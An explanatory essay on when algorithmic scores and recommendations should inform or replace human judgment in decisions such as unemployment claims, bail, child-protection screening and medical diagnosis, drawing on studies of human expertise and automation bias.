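# Human-in-the-loop requirements: when algorithmic outputs should inform human judgment and when they may replace it

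## The question and the argument for human judgment

A human-in-the-loop requirement is a rule that a person must make, approve or be able to change a decision before it takes effect, even where an algorithm has produced an answer. Governments attach such rules to decisions about welfare benefits, bail, child protection and much else. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) counts more than forty such government policies, drawing on a survey by Ben Green. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes the human in the loop as fast becoming the default safeguard in American policy on public-sector AI. The question is whether these rules are a good idea, and when an algorithm's output should only inform a person's judgment about someone and when it may replace it.

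A state agency that decides unemployment claims will serve as the example. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) explains that the agency's clerks have to decide whether the claimant earned enough to qualify and whether she lost her job through no fault of her own. Payroll records usually answer the first question. The second needs almost no investigation when the employer does not dispute a layoff, but it can be much harder in other cases. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) mentions a claimant who remarks in passing that she quit because of worries about staffing and safety. The clerk has to write to her, the employer or both to find out whether those worries meet the legal test, and this can take weeks.

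### Scores, thresholds and recommendations

Suppose the agency buys a model that takes in the recorded facts of a claim (wages, dates, the employer's stated reason) and returns a predictive score. This number estimates, based on patterns in past records, how likely it is that a full investigation would find the claimant ineligible.

A score of 0.7 is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 700 of every 1,000 claims with that score turn out to be ineligible. Even then, the score does not show which 300 or so are eligible. Calibration alone is not enough, since a model that gave every claim the agency's average rate of ineligibility would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell claims apart. Agencies often do not know whether their scores are calibrated. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms in criminal courts, found that very few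 validation studies report calibration.

To act on a score, the agency needs a threshold above which it denies a claim. Let p be the score, read as the probability that the claim is bad, D the harm of denying a good claim, and P the harm of paying a bad one. Denying the claim has an expected harm of (1 − p) × D and paying it has an expected harm of p × P, so denial does less harm only when p is greater than D / (D + P). An agency that considers the two mistakes equally bad should deny claims that score above 0.5. One that considers a wrongful denial four times as bad should deny only those above 0.8, so it would pay a claimant with a score of 0.7 whom the first agency would deny. The two agencies can agree on every fact about her and still treat her differently, which is why Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical.

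A recommendation applies a threshold to a score, so that a judge sees "deny" instead of "0.7". Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, defines it as a "normative mapping from predictions to actions" and shows that the mapping has effects of its own. Kentucky's courts had a points-based score for the risk that a defendant would miss court or be rearrested before trial. McKay (2025) recounts in *Who decides?* that judges saw only whether the risk was low (0–5 points), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24). In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges set no money bail (the sum a defendant must post to leave jail) for anyone at low or moderate risk. The scoring stayed the same, but judges' lenient decisions rose by about half in the cases the recommendation covered. Some of that rise may have come from judges who ignored the risk levels until the law required them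 to consider them. Albright allows for this and still attributes a rise of 30 to 40 percent, in cases near the cut-off, to the recommendation alone. She argues that judges who follow a recommendation take less of the blame if things go wrong.

### From no algorithm to an automatic rule

Albright arranges the possible systems in four steps, which look like this at the benefits agency:

| Arrangement | What the clerk receives | What settles the claim |
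|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | The file | The clerk |
| Score | The file and "0.7" | The clerk |
| Score and recommendation | The file, "0.7" and "deny" | The clerk, on paper |
| Automatic rule | Nothing | The threshold |

In practice, there are degrees between informing human judgment and replacing it. Martin and colleagues rank the uses of AI in unemployment claims by their probable influence on the outcome. Software that turns scanned forms into text ranks near the bottom, followed by tools that summarize documents or check draft decisions for errors. Flagging claims as fraudulent ranks much higher, followed by making a preliminary decision for a clerk to review, and then fully automatic adjudication. They object that regulation with a single threshold puts the same burdens on scanning software as on automatic denials.

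In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a person who acts as a gate from one who acts as a switch. A gate must contribute before the system can produce a decision, while a switch may step in to a system that runs by default. A compulsory sign-off counts as a gate, however routine it has become. Baum and Laux reserve "in the loop" for gates, but a human-in-the-loop requirement in the broader sense covers both a sign-off and a veto, as long as the person can act before the denial takes effect.

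Monitoring checks the system more than individual claims. A supervisor might watch denial rates, or staff might check a random sample of outputs, which Martin and colleagues call a "human alongside the loop". This takes little effort at scale, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that reviewing aggregate performance reveals harm to individuals late. Post-decision review follows an automated decision, usually on request; *How AI Can Learn From the Law* proposes bringing in human judges only on appeal. A claimant is never wrongly denied if a clerk catches the mistake beforehand, but if the agency relies on appeals, she has to know that she can appeal, and she goes without the money until she wins.

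### Advice and replacement

Two clerks at this agency work under the same rules. Each receives the file, the score and the recommendation, and must sign before a decision goes out. When the recommendation is to deny, one clerk notices the remark about unsafe staffing, writes to the claimant and the employer, and decides based on their replies. She would have done the same if the recommendation had been to pay. The other clerk always follows the recommendation. They would look the same on an organization chart, and both are gates in Baum and Laux's terms.

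Advisory use and replacement differ in the weight of the output, which is how far the decision would change if the same case had received a different output. In advisory use, a person decides and treats the output as one input. In replacement, the output settles the case, even if a person formally signs the decision, as when a clerk always agrees with the output.

The weight a clerk gives to a recommendation can be measured, at least in principle. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) starts from what one decision-maker would do under each possible recommendation. Suppose each clerk judged the same 100 claims twice, first with every claim marked "deny" and then, with no memory of the first round, with every claim marked "pay". The investigating clerk might deny 34 in the first round and 30 in the second, a weight of 4 percentage points. Her colleague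 would deny 100 and then none, a weight of 100 points. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) define much the same quantity, which they call "algorithmic sensitivity", as the probability of a favorable decision when the officer sees the more favorable score minus the probability when the officer sees the less favorable one, for the same people.

They also measured it in the field. At a selective American university, they built two admissions models of similar accuracy that gave different scores to 73 percent of 19,545 applications, then randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. Showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is good evidence against anything like automatic agreement, but the scores may still have had some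 influence. The margin of error extends to about one percentage point, and only around 4 percent of these applicants were admitted, so the effect could be as large as a quarter of the base rate.

The same experiment shows why agreement with a model is a poor measure of how much weight people give it, since someone may agree with a good model nine times in ten without giving it any weight. Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, which could happen if officers were following the score or if officers and models were independently picking the same strong applicants. The random swap of scores suggests that the second explanation was mostly right.

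The weight an output carries also varies from case to case. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded middling scores and attended to extreme ones. Giving an output little weight is not good in itself, since a clerk whose decisions never change with the output gets nothing from the model. Weight is a matter of degree, and there is no obvious point at which advice becomes replacement, but laws that regulate decisions "based solely on automated processing", such as the EU's data protection regulation, have to draw a line.

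### The argument for requiring a human

The usual case for a human-in-the-loop requirement is that it produces better decisions than the model would alone. Spelled out, it needs five premises:

1. The model lacks information that is relevant to the case.
2. The reviewer has that information, or can get it.
3. The reviewer can tell when the information justifies an override, a decision that departs from the model's recommendation.
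4. Seeing the model's output does not destroy that ability.
5. The gain from better decisions exceeds the cost and delay of review.

In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation, a model predicts from recorded facts, X, while a judge predicts from X and also from U, the facts nobody recorded, such as a defendant's remorse. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report on public benefits, likewise credits human oversight with bringing in context that the system lacks or cannot interpret. The claimant's unsafe workplace is such a fact, because a person can learn of it but nobody gave it to the model.

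A human reviewer may not have the information the model lacks. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) treats whether the reviewer has it as a separate question, one that requires knowing how the work is actually done. A clerk with a few minutes per claim and the same form the model used has only the information the model had. Australia's compliance officers had better information before Robodebt, the automated scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, because they asked for it. An article in Tech Policy Press recalls that they contacted recipients whose payments had been flagged and tried to resolve the discrepancies with them.

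Premise 3 requires that the wrong outputs a reviewer corrects outweigh the right ones she spoils. She does not have to be right every time, but letting her use U also adds noise, ε, to the prediction. A judge, for example, may be swayed by fatigue, a defendant's demeanor, or a vivid detail that predicts nothing. Premise 4 adds that she must meet this requirement after seeing the algorithm's output, which creates a risk of automation bias. Automation bias means following an automated output, or failing to act without one, when the available evidence points the other way.

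Premise 5 concerns the other people in the queue. While staff spend an hour on one disputed resignation, others wait for rent money. Martin and colleagues report that 97 percent of unemployment claims were paid on time before the pandemic, and fewer than 60 percent once applications surged.

All five conditions have to hold, and they may hold for only some claims. They plausibly hold for disputed resignations, but the first fails for undisputed layoffs because there is little left to find out. A rule that a person must review every claim therefore needs more support than a rule that covers only disputed claims.

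A separate argument, which does not rely on these premises, is that the state owes people a human decision-maker for some decisions, however accurate the model is. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human in the loop might play, and several have little to do with accuracy. One is to protect the dignity of the person affected, and another is to give her reasons she can accept or contest. On this view, evidence that a model makes fewer mistakes than a clerk would not settle whether it should replace the clerk. Defenders of the view still have to say whether a clerk who always agrees with the model gives the claimant what she is owed.

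### The case against

Opponents first question how reliable the human reviewers would be. Magesh and colleagues describe American benefits administration as "benefits roulette", in which the outcome may depend more on who gets the file than on what is in it. According to Martin and colleagues, nearly half of the denials of food assistance in 2022 rested on an incorrect human decision or went out without proper notice. Judges do not seem much more consistent. In bail data that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent almost as often as those at 48 percent. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90 percent of the bail judges in the study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

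The other objection is that human review can reassure people without protecting them. Spatola warns that policymakers may "confuse human presence with human judgment", especially where an agency bought the system to save time. Green has argued that oversight rules can make matters worse by making faulty algorithms seem legitimate.

Evidence from Michigan's unemployment agency supports both sides. The agency's fraud-detection system, MIDAS, charged people with fraud and began seizing wages and tax refunds with no human involved. Crootof and colleagues cite an audit that found 93 percent of those accusations were wrong, compared with 44 percent when a person had reviewed the case. Supporters of review can cite the lower error rate, although cases were not randomly assigned to reviewers and the two groups may have differed from the start. Opponents can argue that human review is a weak safeguard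 if 44 percent of the accusations that pass it are wrong.

Human judgment can also narrow or widen racial disparities. Lee and colleagues summarize research on a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that compared the rates at which Black and white children were referred for investigation. The gap was 20 percent under the algorithm alone, and call screeners using their own judgment narrowed it to 9 percent. They also summarize Albright's work on Kentucky, where judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, which widened the gap.

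## Information the model does not have

Psychologists were arguing over the first three premises long before agencies bought software to score claims. In 1942 Gordon Allport objected to the reasoning that a delinquent from a broken home has an 80 percent chance of reoffending because 80 percent of such delinquents do. He wrote that the particular delinquent was certain either to reoffend or not to, and that someone who knew all the causes in his case could say which. Paul Meehl made the dispute empirical in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He compared statistical predictions, made by applying an equation or a table to recorded facts, with clinical predictions, in which a professional studies the case and reaches a conclusion that Grove and Meehl later described as "impressionistic" and "in the head". The equations usually did at least as well. By the time of Meehl's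 1996 preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, there were 136 studies, and no more than 5 percent of them favored the clinician.

Meehl accepted that a clinician should sometimes override the equation. Suppose it predicts that a man will go to the movies tonight, but the clinician knows that he has just broken his leg. The equation doesn't account for the injury, so she should predict that he will stay home. According to the encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl*, this case is easy because the broken leg is an objective fact, she can be almost certain of it, and it is strongly linked to staying home. Meehl thought that clinicians rarely have such clear evidence, and he warned that people who are free to make exceptions see too many of them.

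Suppose the equation gives the man a 90 percent chance of going, or odds of 9 to 1. A new fact divides those odds by the number of times as common it is among people who stay home as among people who go, comparing only people whom the equation treats alike. To make staying home the better bet, the fact must be more than nine times as common among those who stay. A broken leg easily meets that threshold. But suppose the clinician learns only that he slept badly, and that bad sleep is twice as common among those who stay home. The odds fall to 9 to 2, so he still has an 82 percent chance of going, and a clinician who overrides the equation for that reason will be wrong about four times in five. She would do better to follow the equation, even though her fact is relevant and the equation lacks it. A weak fact can justify an override only when the prediction was already close to even.

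### What a model can be missing

Sometimes nobody recorded the fact, as with the claimant who quit over unsafe staffing. A reviewer can learn such things only by asking.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows what can happen when an agency removes the people who used to find the missing fact. Welfare payments depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax data gave only a yearly total. The software divided that total by 26 and used the result as the income for every fortnight. For example, a person might earn A$26,000 between July, when the Australian tax year starts, and December, then lose her job and claim benefits from January to June, correctly reporting no income. Averaging would give her A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. The dates when she worked would clear her. Compliance officers used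 to get those dates by contacting people, but under Robodebt the recipient had to produce old payslips, and if she did not, the agency could use the average. The officers had not needed better judgment than the software, only the dates, which they could get by phone. A reviewer who saw only the averaged figures would have had no reason to reject them.

A model can also receive a false value for a fact that someone recorded correctly. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe a software fault at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County. Some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the model scored certain families as if parts of their history did not exist. A person would need access to the original records, not just the score, to notice the error.

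Circumstances can change after the data were collected. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which child-protection teams could consult a risk score, based on past welfare records, for some of the families reported to them. Notes of the teams' discussions suggest that the score made the teams pay more attention to what had changed in a family since its earlier contacts with the agency. A reviewer is best placed to notice such changes because she has the new report.

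Finally, the model may predict something other than what the agency cares about. The score in Grimon and Mills's trial estimated how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years. The teams, however, had to decide whether an investigation would help, and another visit may do little for a high-risk child whom the agency already knows well. Children's health improved although the teams did not investigate more of the high-scoring children, and Grimon and Mills think the teams were considering who would benefit. They also estimate that the teams with the score did better than the score alone would have done. But a reviewer cannot tell from an individual file that a model has the wrong target without knowing how the developers built the tool. If the agency knows this too, it may do better to change the target than to rely on each reviewer to correct for it.

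### Testing whether experts know more than the data

Let Y be the outcome, such as whether a claim turns out to be bad. X is again the recorded data, and V is whatever else a person could learn (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's U). At best, a model can extract from X the probability of Y given X, or P(Y | X). Someone who also knows V could in principle reach P(Y | X, V). The first premise is that these two probabilities differ, and for an override they must fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The second is that the reviewer observes V, and the third is that she gives it roughly the weight it deserves.

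V is by definition absent from the data, so it is hard to check whether anyone uses it. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) offers an indirect test. Suppose a doctor's decisions depend only on X and random noise. Then among patients with the same X, the ones she admits should do no better or worse than the ones she sends home. In symbols, if H is her judgment, Y is independent of H given X. If her judgments predict the outcome among patients with the same X, she must be using information that the data leave out.

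To run the test, Alur and colleagues pair patients with identical recorded features, swap the doctors' two decisions in a random selection of pairs, and count the mistakes. They repeat the swapping and counting 1,000 times. If the doctors know nothing beyond the recorded features, the swaps should reduce mistakes about as often as they increase them.

One study examined 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding, whom doctors had to either admit or send home. A standard score estimates each patient's risk from nine features. These do not include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and which a doctor can ask about. The study compared 1,000 pairs of patients with identical features. In 44 pairs, doctors admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two later had a bad outcome. The doctors had admitted that patient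 in 42 of these pairs and sent that patient home in the other two.

This is strong evidence that the doctors knew something the nine features did not contain. However, a bad outcome could mean urgent treatment in the hospital, which is easier for admitted patients to receive. Alur and colleagues reduce this problem by counting readmissions within 30 days, and point out that a different specialist usually decided on the treatment.

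Yet the doctors were less accurate than the score. Their decisions were right for 55 percent of patients, while a rule of admitting everyone who scored above 1 was right for 60 percent and caught nearly as many of the serious cases (98 percent, against the doctors' 99). An expert can be less accurate than a model and still have information it lacks. Suppose Y = X + V, where X is either 10 or −10 and V is either 1 or −1. A model that uses only X predicts 10 or −10 and is always off by 1. An expert sees both X and V but counts each as only 1 or −1. She predicts 2 when Y is 11 and 0 when Y is 9, and she is always off by 9. But the model predicts 10 in both of those cases, and her answer shows whether Y is 11 or 9.

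So an expert's judgment may be worth considering even when it should not replace the model's prediction. In this example, replacing the model's prediction with hers would make the forecast less accurate, whereas using her answer to adjust the model's would make it perfect. Most human-in-the-loop requirements let the reviewer replace the output, so a positive result on this test is not enough to justify them.

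### Bail judges who overrode the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues measured how such a power to override affects accuracy. They studied 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain, and they departed from the recommendation in 18 percent of cases. They detained 12 percent of the defendants whom the algorithm would have released, and released 54 percent of those it would have detained. By law, the judges were to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or another arrest. Their official aim was therefore the same as the model's target, which makes the setting unusually good for comparing the two.

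A judge who releases more defendants will usually see more misconduct, even if she predicts it well. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of her defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if she had released the 80 percent with the lowest scores.

Some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail, so nobody could observe whether they would have missed court. But the misconduct rate for the whole group could be estimated because the court's judges rotated through shifts. Defendants arrested at around the same time got a strict or a lenient judge more or less by chance, which made each judge's defendants comparable to the others'. If one judge had released everybody below a given score, the misconduct rate among them would estimate the rate for all defendants below that score.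 Where no judge had released quite everybody, Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people she released, drew a line through the points, and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent. They repeated this at different cut-offs to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at every judge's release rate.

Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (about 15 percent) higher under the judges' decisions than it would have been under the algorithm's at the same release rates. An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69 percent did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. About 15.9 percent of the people they released committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7 percent if they had released everyone. If that estimate is right, the people they kept in jail were on average less risky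 than the people they released.

These results depend on extending the line correctly. In a more cautious analysis, Angelova and colleagues extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst case for everyone else. At least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

The remaining 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. That share is an estimate, and the true one could be close to zero or above 20 percent. Only 5 percent beat a more sophisticated algorithm. The differences between judges were not just luck, because how a judge did in the first half of her cases predicted how she did in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise. The version of the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* reports the same 90–10 split.

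To find out what the better judges did differently, Angelova and colleagues compared the judges who almost certainly did worse than the algorithm with all the others, a broader group than the top 10 percent. Both groups used the recorded facts in much the same way and overrode the algorithm about as often and for similar defendants, but they used V differently. The weaker judges were less willing to release people who had no phone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted much. They were more willing to release people for whom a pretrial officer had noted aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less on race.

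The weaker judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. When someone else on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges became 5.6 percentage points less likely to release people over their next four shifts, while the better judges did not change. This illustrates Meehl's warning, since a vivid case can feel like a reason for an exception even when it has no bearing on the person in court.

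Some of the better judges' advantage may not come from prediction. They ordered drug and alcohol conditions more often and relied less on money bail, and treatment might itself prevent misconduct. The study also provides little evidence about judges who look for new facts, because the judges in it usually made up their minds from a written report before the hearing. The hearing lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. Most of them made poor use of the little extra information they had, which is evidence against the third premise. It is unclear whether they would have done better after a proper interview, because an interview supplies both useful facts and misleading impressions.

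### Call screeners with the wrong scores

The screeners at the Allegheny hotline had much more information than the judges. They heard the caller's allegation and could search the county's records on the family. They also saw the tool's score, from 1 to 20, to help them decide whether to send an investigator. Because De-Arteaga and colleagues could recalculate the score the tool should have shown, the fault gave them a rare chance to see how professionals respond to a wrong score.

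The screeners' decisions followed the correct score, which they had not seen, more closely than the displayed score. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the others. They were as likely to investigate families in the highest risk category even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low as when the tool recommended it. These seem to have been good decisions, because investigators opened a case for more than half of the underscored families in the 11–15 range, compared with 15 percent of the others.

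Screeners were less successful when the score was too high. The tool marked the riskiest calls for mandatory investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. Screeners investigated 66 percent of all marked calls and 57 percent of those marked by mistake, so they were more skeptical of the false alarms but still investigated most of them. At lower scores, they showed little sign of recognizing overestimates.

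De-Arteaga and colleagues treat the recalculated score as the right one, so most of their evidence shows screeners recovering information in X that the fault had garbled, rather than adding V. It doesn't establish that the screeners knew more than a working model. They could have reached the same decisions without noticing the fault, by reading the records and giving the score limited weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that learning the job before the tool arrived helped the screeners, and they wonder whether later recruits would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that senior screeners at the same hotline sent more calls for investigation than junior ones who faced similar cases and scores, though this doesn't necessarily mean that their decisions were more accurate.

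Differences in the information available and the quality of the algorithms partly explain why the bail judges and the call screeners had different results. The screeners had independent access to the evidence, and the score was sometimes badly wrong, so there were large errors to find. The judges had a working algorithm and a short report. Neither study shows how far seeing an algorithm's output distorts judgment (automation bias), because everyone in both studies saw one.

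### College advisers

Advisers at Georgia State University had more opportunity than either group to learn V, because they talked to the same students for years. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied a program there in which software flagged students at risk and advisers decided what to do. One student had a medical condition that made long walks difficult, so the adviser arranged classes close to each other. Another was at college only under pressure from a father who had never been able to go, so the adviser looked for courses that might inspire the student.

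Schechtman and colleagues adapted Alur and colleagues' test to 20 kinds of action that advisers recorded, such as correcting a schedule or warning a student about slow progress. For five of them, the adviser's choice predicted the student's grades or return the following term in a way that the recorded data could not explain. These five kinds made up two-thirds of the advisers' actions, so Schechtman and colleagues call up to two-thirds of the actions potentially expert.

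An emergency doctor's decision to admit a patient is close to a prediction, but advice to a student can change the outcome being predicted. Schechtman and colleagues prove that data on X, actions and outcomes cannot by themselves show whether an adviser noticed something about a student or changed the student's outcome. They require an expert action to help the student, to depend on V, and to help more because of V. A positive test is necessary for this but not sufficient. Three of the five actions predicted worse results, probably because the advisers were reaching students who were already in trouble. Another, recommending a schedule, predicted that students would return, but students who ask about next term's classes are probably already planning to.

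The advisers' notes help to separate these explanations, and they describe many facts that no database held. Still, two-thirds is probably too high, because for X, Schechtman and colleagues used what the university knew when the student enrolled, such as high-school grades and test scores. A real warning system would also use last term's grades, and some of what looks like V in this study may simply be information those grades contain.

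### Giving the information to the model

If a fact matters, the agency could give it to the model instead of employing someone to know it. Much of the information the models lacked in these studies already existed in writing. The bail reports contained officers' notes that the scoring formula ignored, and Angelova and colleagues suggest adding the facts that skilled judges use. In Georgia State advisers' notes, Schechtman and colleagues identified 166 reasons for telling students to make an appointment. Of these, 109 were low engagement, which often meant that the student had missed an appointment or never booked one, and a university calendar can supply that information. Australian employers now report wages to the tax office every payday, so nobody needs to estimate earnings by averaging a year's income.

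Models that read free text make this objection stronger. An equation can estimate the effect of a broken leg only if enough people in its data have broken their legs, but a language model can already infer that such people tend to stay home. It can also read the remark about unsafe staffing as easily as a clerk can. A requirement that was justified for a score built from wages and dates may therefore not be justified for a model that reads the whole file.

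Reading the remark does not settle the claim, because the file does not show whether the workplace was unsafe. Someone still has to get that information from the employer or a coworker. Software can ask them too, provided the agency has set it up to do so and they answer honestly. Schechtman and colleagues argue that students may need a relationship with an adviser before they disclose something sensitive, and that collecting such facts as data creates privacy risks that a conversation avoids. This seems plausible for a student with nowhere to live, but it is less obviously true of a benefits claimant, who may be more afraid of an official than of a form. Schechtman and colleagues also doubt that language models can handle rare cases well, but that claim is about the models available in 2025 and has to be tested again on newer ones.

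Giving a model more information does not correct a wrong target. A model trained to predict foster care will not predict whether a visit would help, even if it is given every case note. Models and people are more evenly matched at catching false records. A better model may detect that two records disagree, as may a clerk who has time to look at both, but it will not be able to identify a false entry from that entry alone.

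An agency can check whether its clerks still have any information that a new model lacks by pairing claims that received the same score and seeing whether the clerks' decisions predict which one was invalid. Alur and colleagues point out that claims can be matched on the model's own prediction, so the agency does not need to find two claimants with identical files. Someone must independently establish whether each claim was valid, because otherwise a wrongful denial that the claimant never appeals will look correct.

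## Automation bias: how seeing an output changes judgment

The fourth premise of the argument for human review is that reviewers can still tell when an output is wrong after seeing it. Automation bias threatens that premise through two kinds of error. A clerk makes an error of commission when she follows a wrong output against the available evidence, such as by denying a claim on the model's recommendation when a letter in the file proves the claimant eligible. She may do this even when she knows the facts that make the claimant eligible. She makes an error of omission when she fails to act because the system raised no alarm, such as by paying a claim that had no fraud flag when the wage records plainly conflict.

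*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues. Pilots in a simulator faced an engine fire, and an automated checklist advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. The cockpit indicators contradicted this advice, but 75 percent of the pilots followed it. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25 percent shut down the wrong engine.

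### When following a wrong output is reasonable

A person can follow a wrong output without being biased. Jovchevski and colleagues compare two pilots who follow the same mistaken navigation instruction. They attribute automation bias only to the pilot whose instruments visibly conflict with the instruction, since the other has nothing to contradict it. They would also excuse someone whose workload left no reasonable chance to check. If an agency gives its clerks twenty seconds per claim, the agency is at fault for the resulting errors.

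Contrary evidence also has to be strong enough to justify overriding the output. A claimant's vagueness about dates, for example, may be relevant but too weak to outweigh a recommendation to pay from a model that is usually right. A clerk who follows that recommendation is right to do so, even if the claim turns out to be invalid. An auditor who sees only that claim may call it automation bias, but it takes many cases to show whether a clerk relies on the model too much.

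Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias into a weak form, in which a person does not look at the evidence, and a strong form, in which the person looks at it but defers to the system anyway. Reminding people to look at the evidence would help with the weak form at most.

Automation bias is easy to confuse with anchoring and algorithm aversion. Anchoring means staying too close to the first figure or answer one considers, whether it came from a machine, a colleague or one's own first impression. Algorithm aversion is nearly the opposite of automation bias. People discount an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make mistakes, even when it does better than the human alternative.

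Some of what researchers call automation bias may simply be deference to advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, credited either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. A clerk who reviews a colleague's draft decision may therefore be about as prone to defer to it as one who reviews a model's.

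### Experiments with wrong outputs

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, 80 students had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. For half of the students, an aid announced the events and recommended a response, but it missed six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate.

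The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for the students without it. They also followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. They still gave more correct responses overall, 88.7 compared with 83.7, because the aid helped them with the other 88 events. They got about 11 more right on those events and about 6 fewer on the 12 where the aid failed. If they had kept relying on it in the same way, the gains and losses would have balanced once it failed on about one event in five.

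So an aid can cause automation bias and still be worth having. The result is less encouraging for human review, because the aid alone would have been right on 88 events, and the students added less than one correct response even though they had perfectly accurate instruments to check it against.

Radiologists are also susceptible to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The researchers had simulated the system so that its suggestions were all correct for the first 10 images and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

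| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists correctly rated fewer than half of the images that came with wrong suggestions. These figures compare ratings made with right and wrong suggestions, with no baseline for unaided ratings, so part of the gap reflects the help that right suggestions gave. Sánchez adds that real systems are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40 and that no patient's care depended on these ratings. The experiment shows that radiologists are vulnerable to bad advice, but not how much harm this does in a clinic.

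An eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews did include a comparison without advice. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases both with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71 percent without prompts to 39 percent with them. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, they looked at these cancers less often and for less time with the prompts. This is direct evidence against the fourth premise, since the readers found more of these cancers on their own. But the study was small, and the researchers deliberately chose a set of cases with many AI errors.

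Language models raise the same problem, and their output is more persuasive because it is a fluent diagnosis instead of a mark on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

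After statistical adjustment, physicians who received the planted errors scored 14 percentage points lower for diagnostic reasoning (confidence interval about 8 to 20 points). Their first-choice diagnoses were right 76 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent in the other group. Since half of the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably close to 28 points. Physicians could choose whether to use the recommendations, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 percent did. But both groups had AI advice, so the trial does not show whether the misled physicians did worse than they would have without AI.

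By contrast, in Lee and colleagues' admissions experiment, described in the first section, showing admissions officers the higher of two scores had no detectable effect on an applicant's chances. They also found no steady increase in the effect as the gap between the two scores grew, and no overall effect among applicants who scored 9 or 10 out of 10 on at least one model. The officers may have given the scores little weight, or they may have used them but ignored modest differences. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but under either one, the officers were not simply adopting the score they saw.

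The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention and attached no recommendation. The officers were experienced and read recommendation letters that the models never received. The experiment also included no deliberate errors for them to catch. It shows that the officers were not swayed by arbitrary differences between two reasonable models, which is easier than noticing that a confident diagnosis is wrong.

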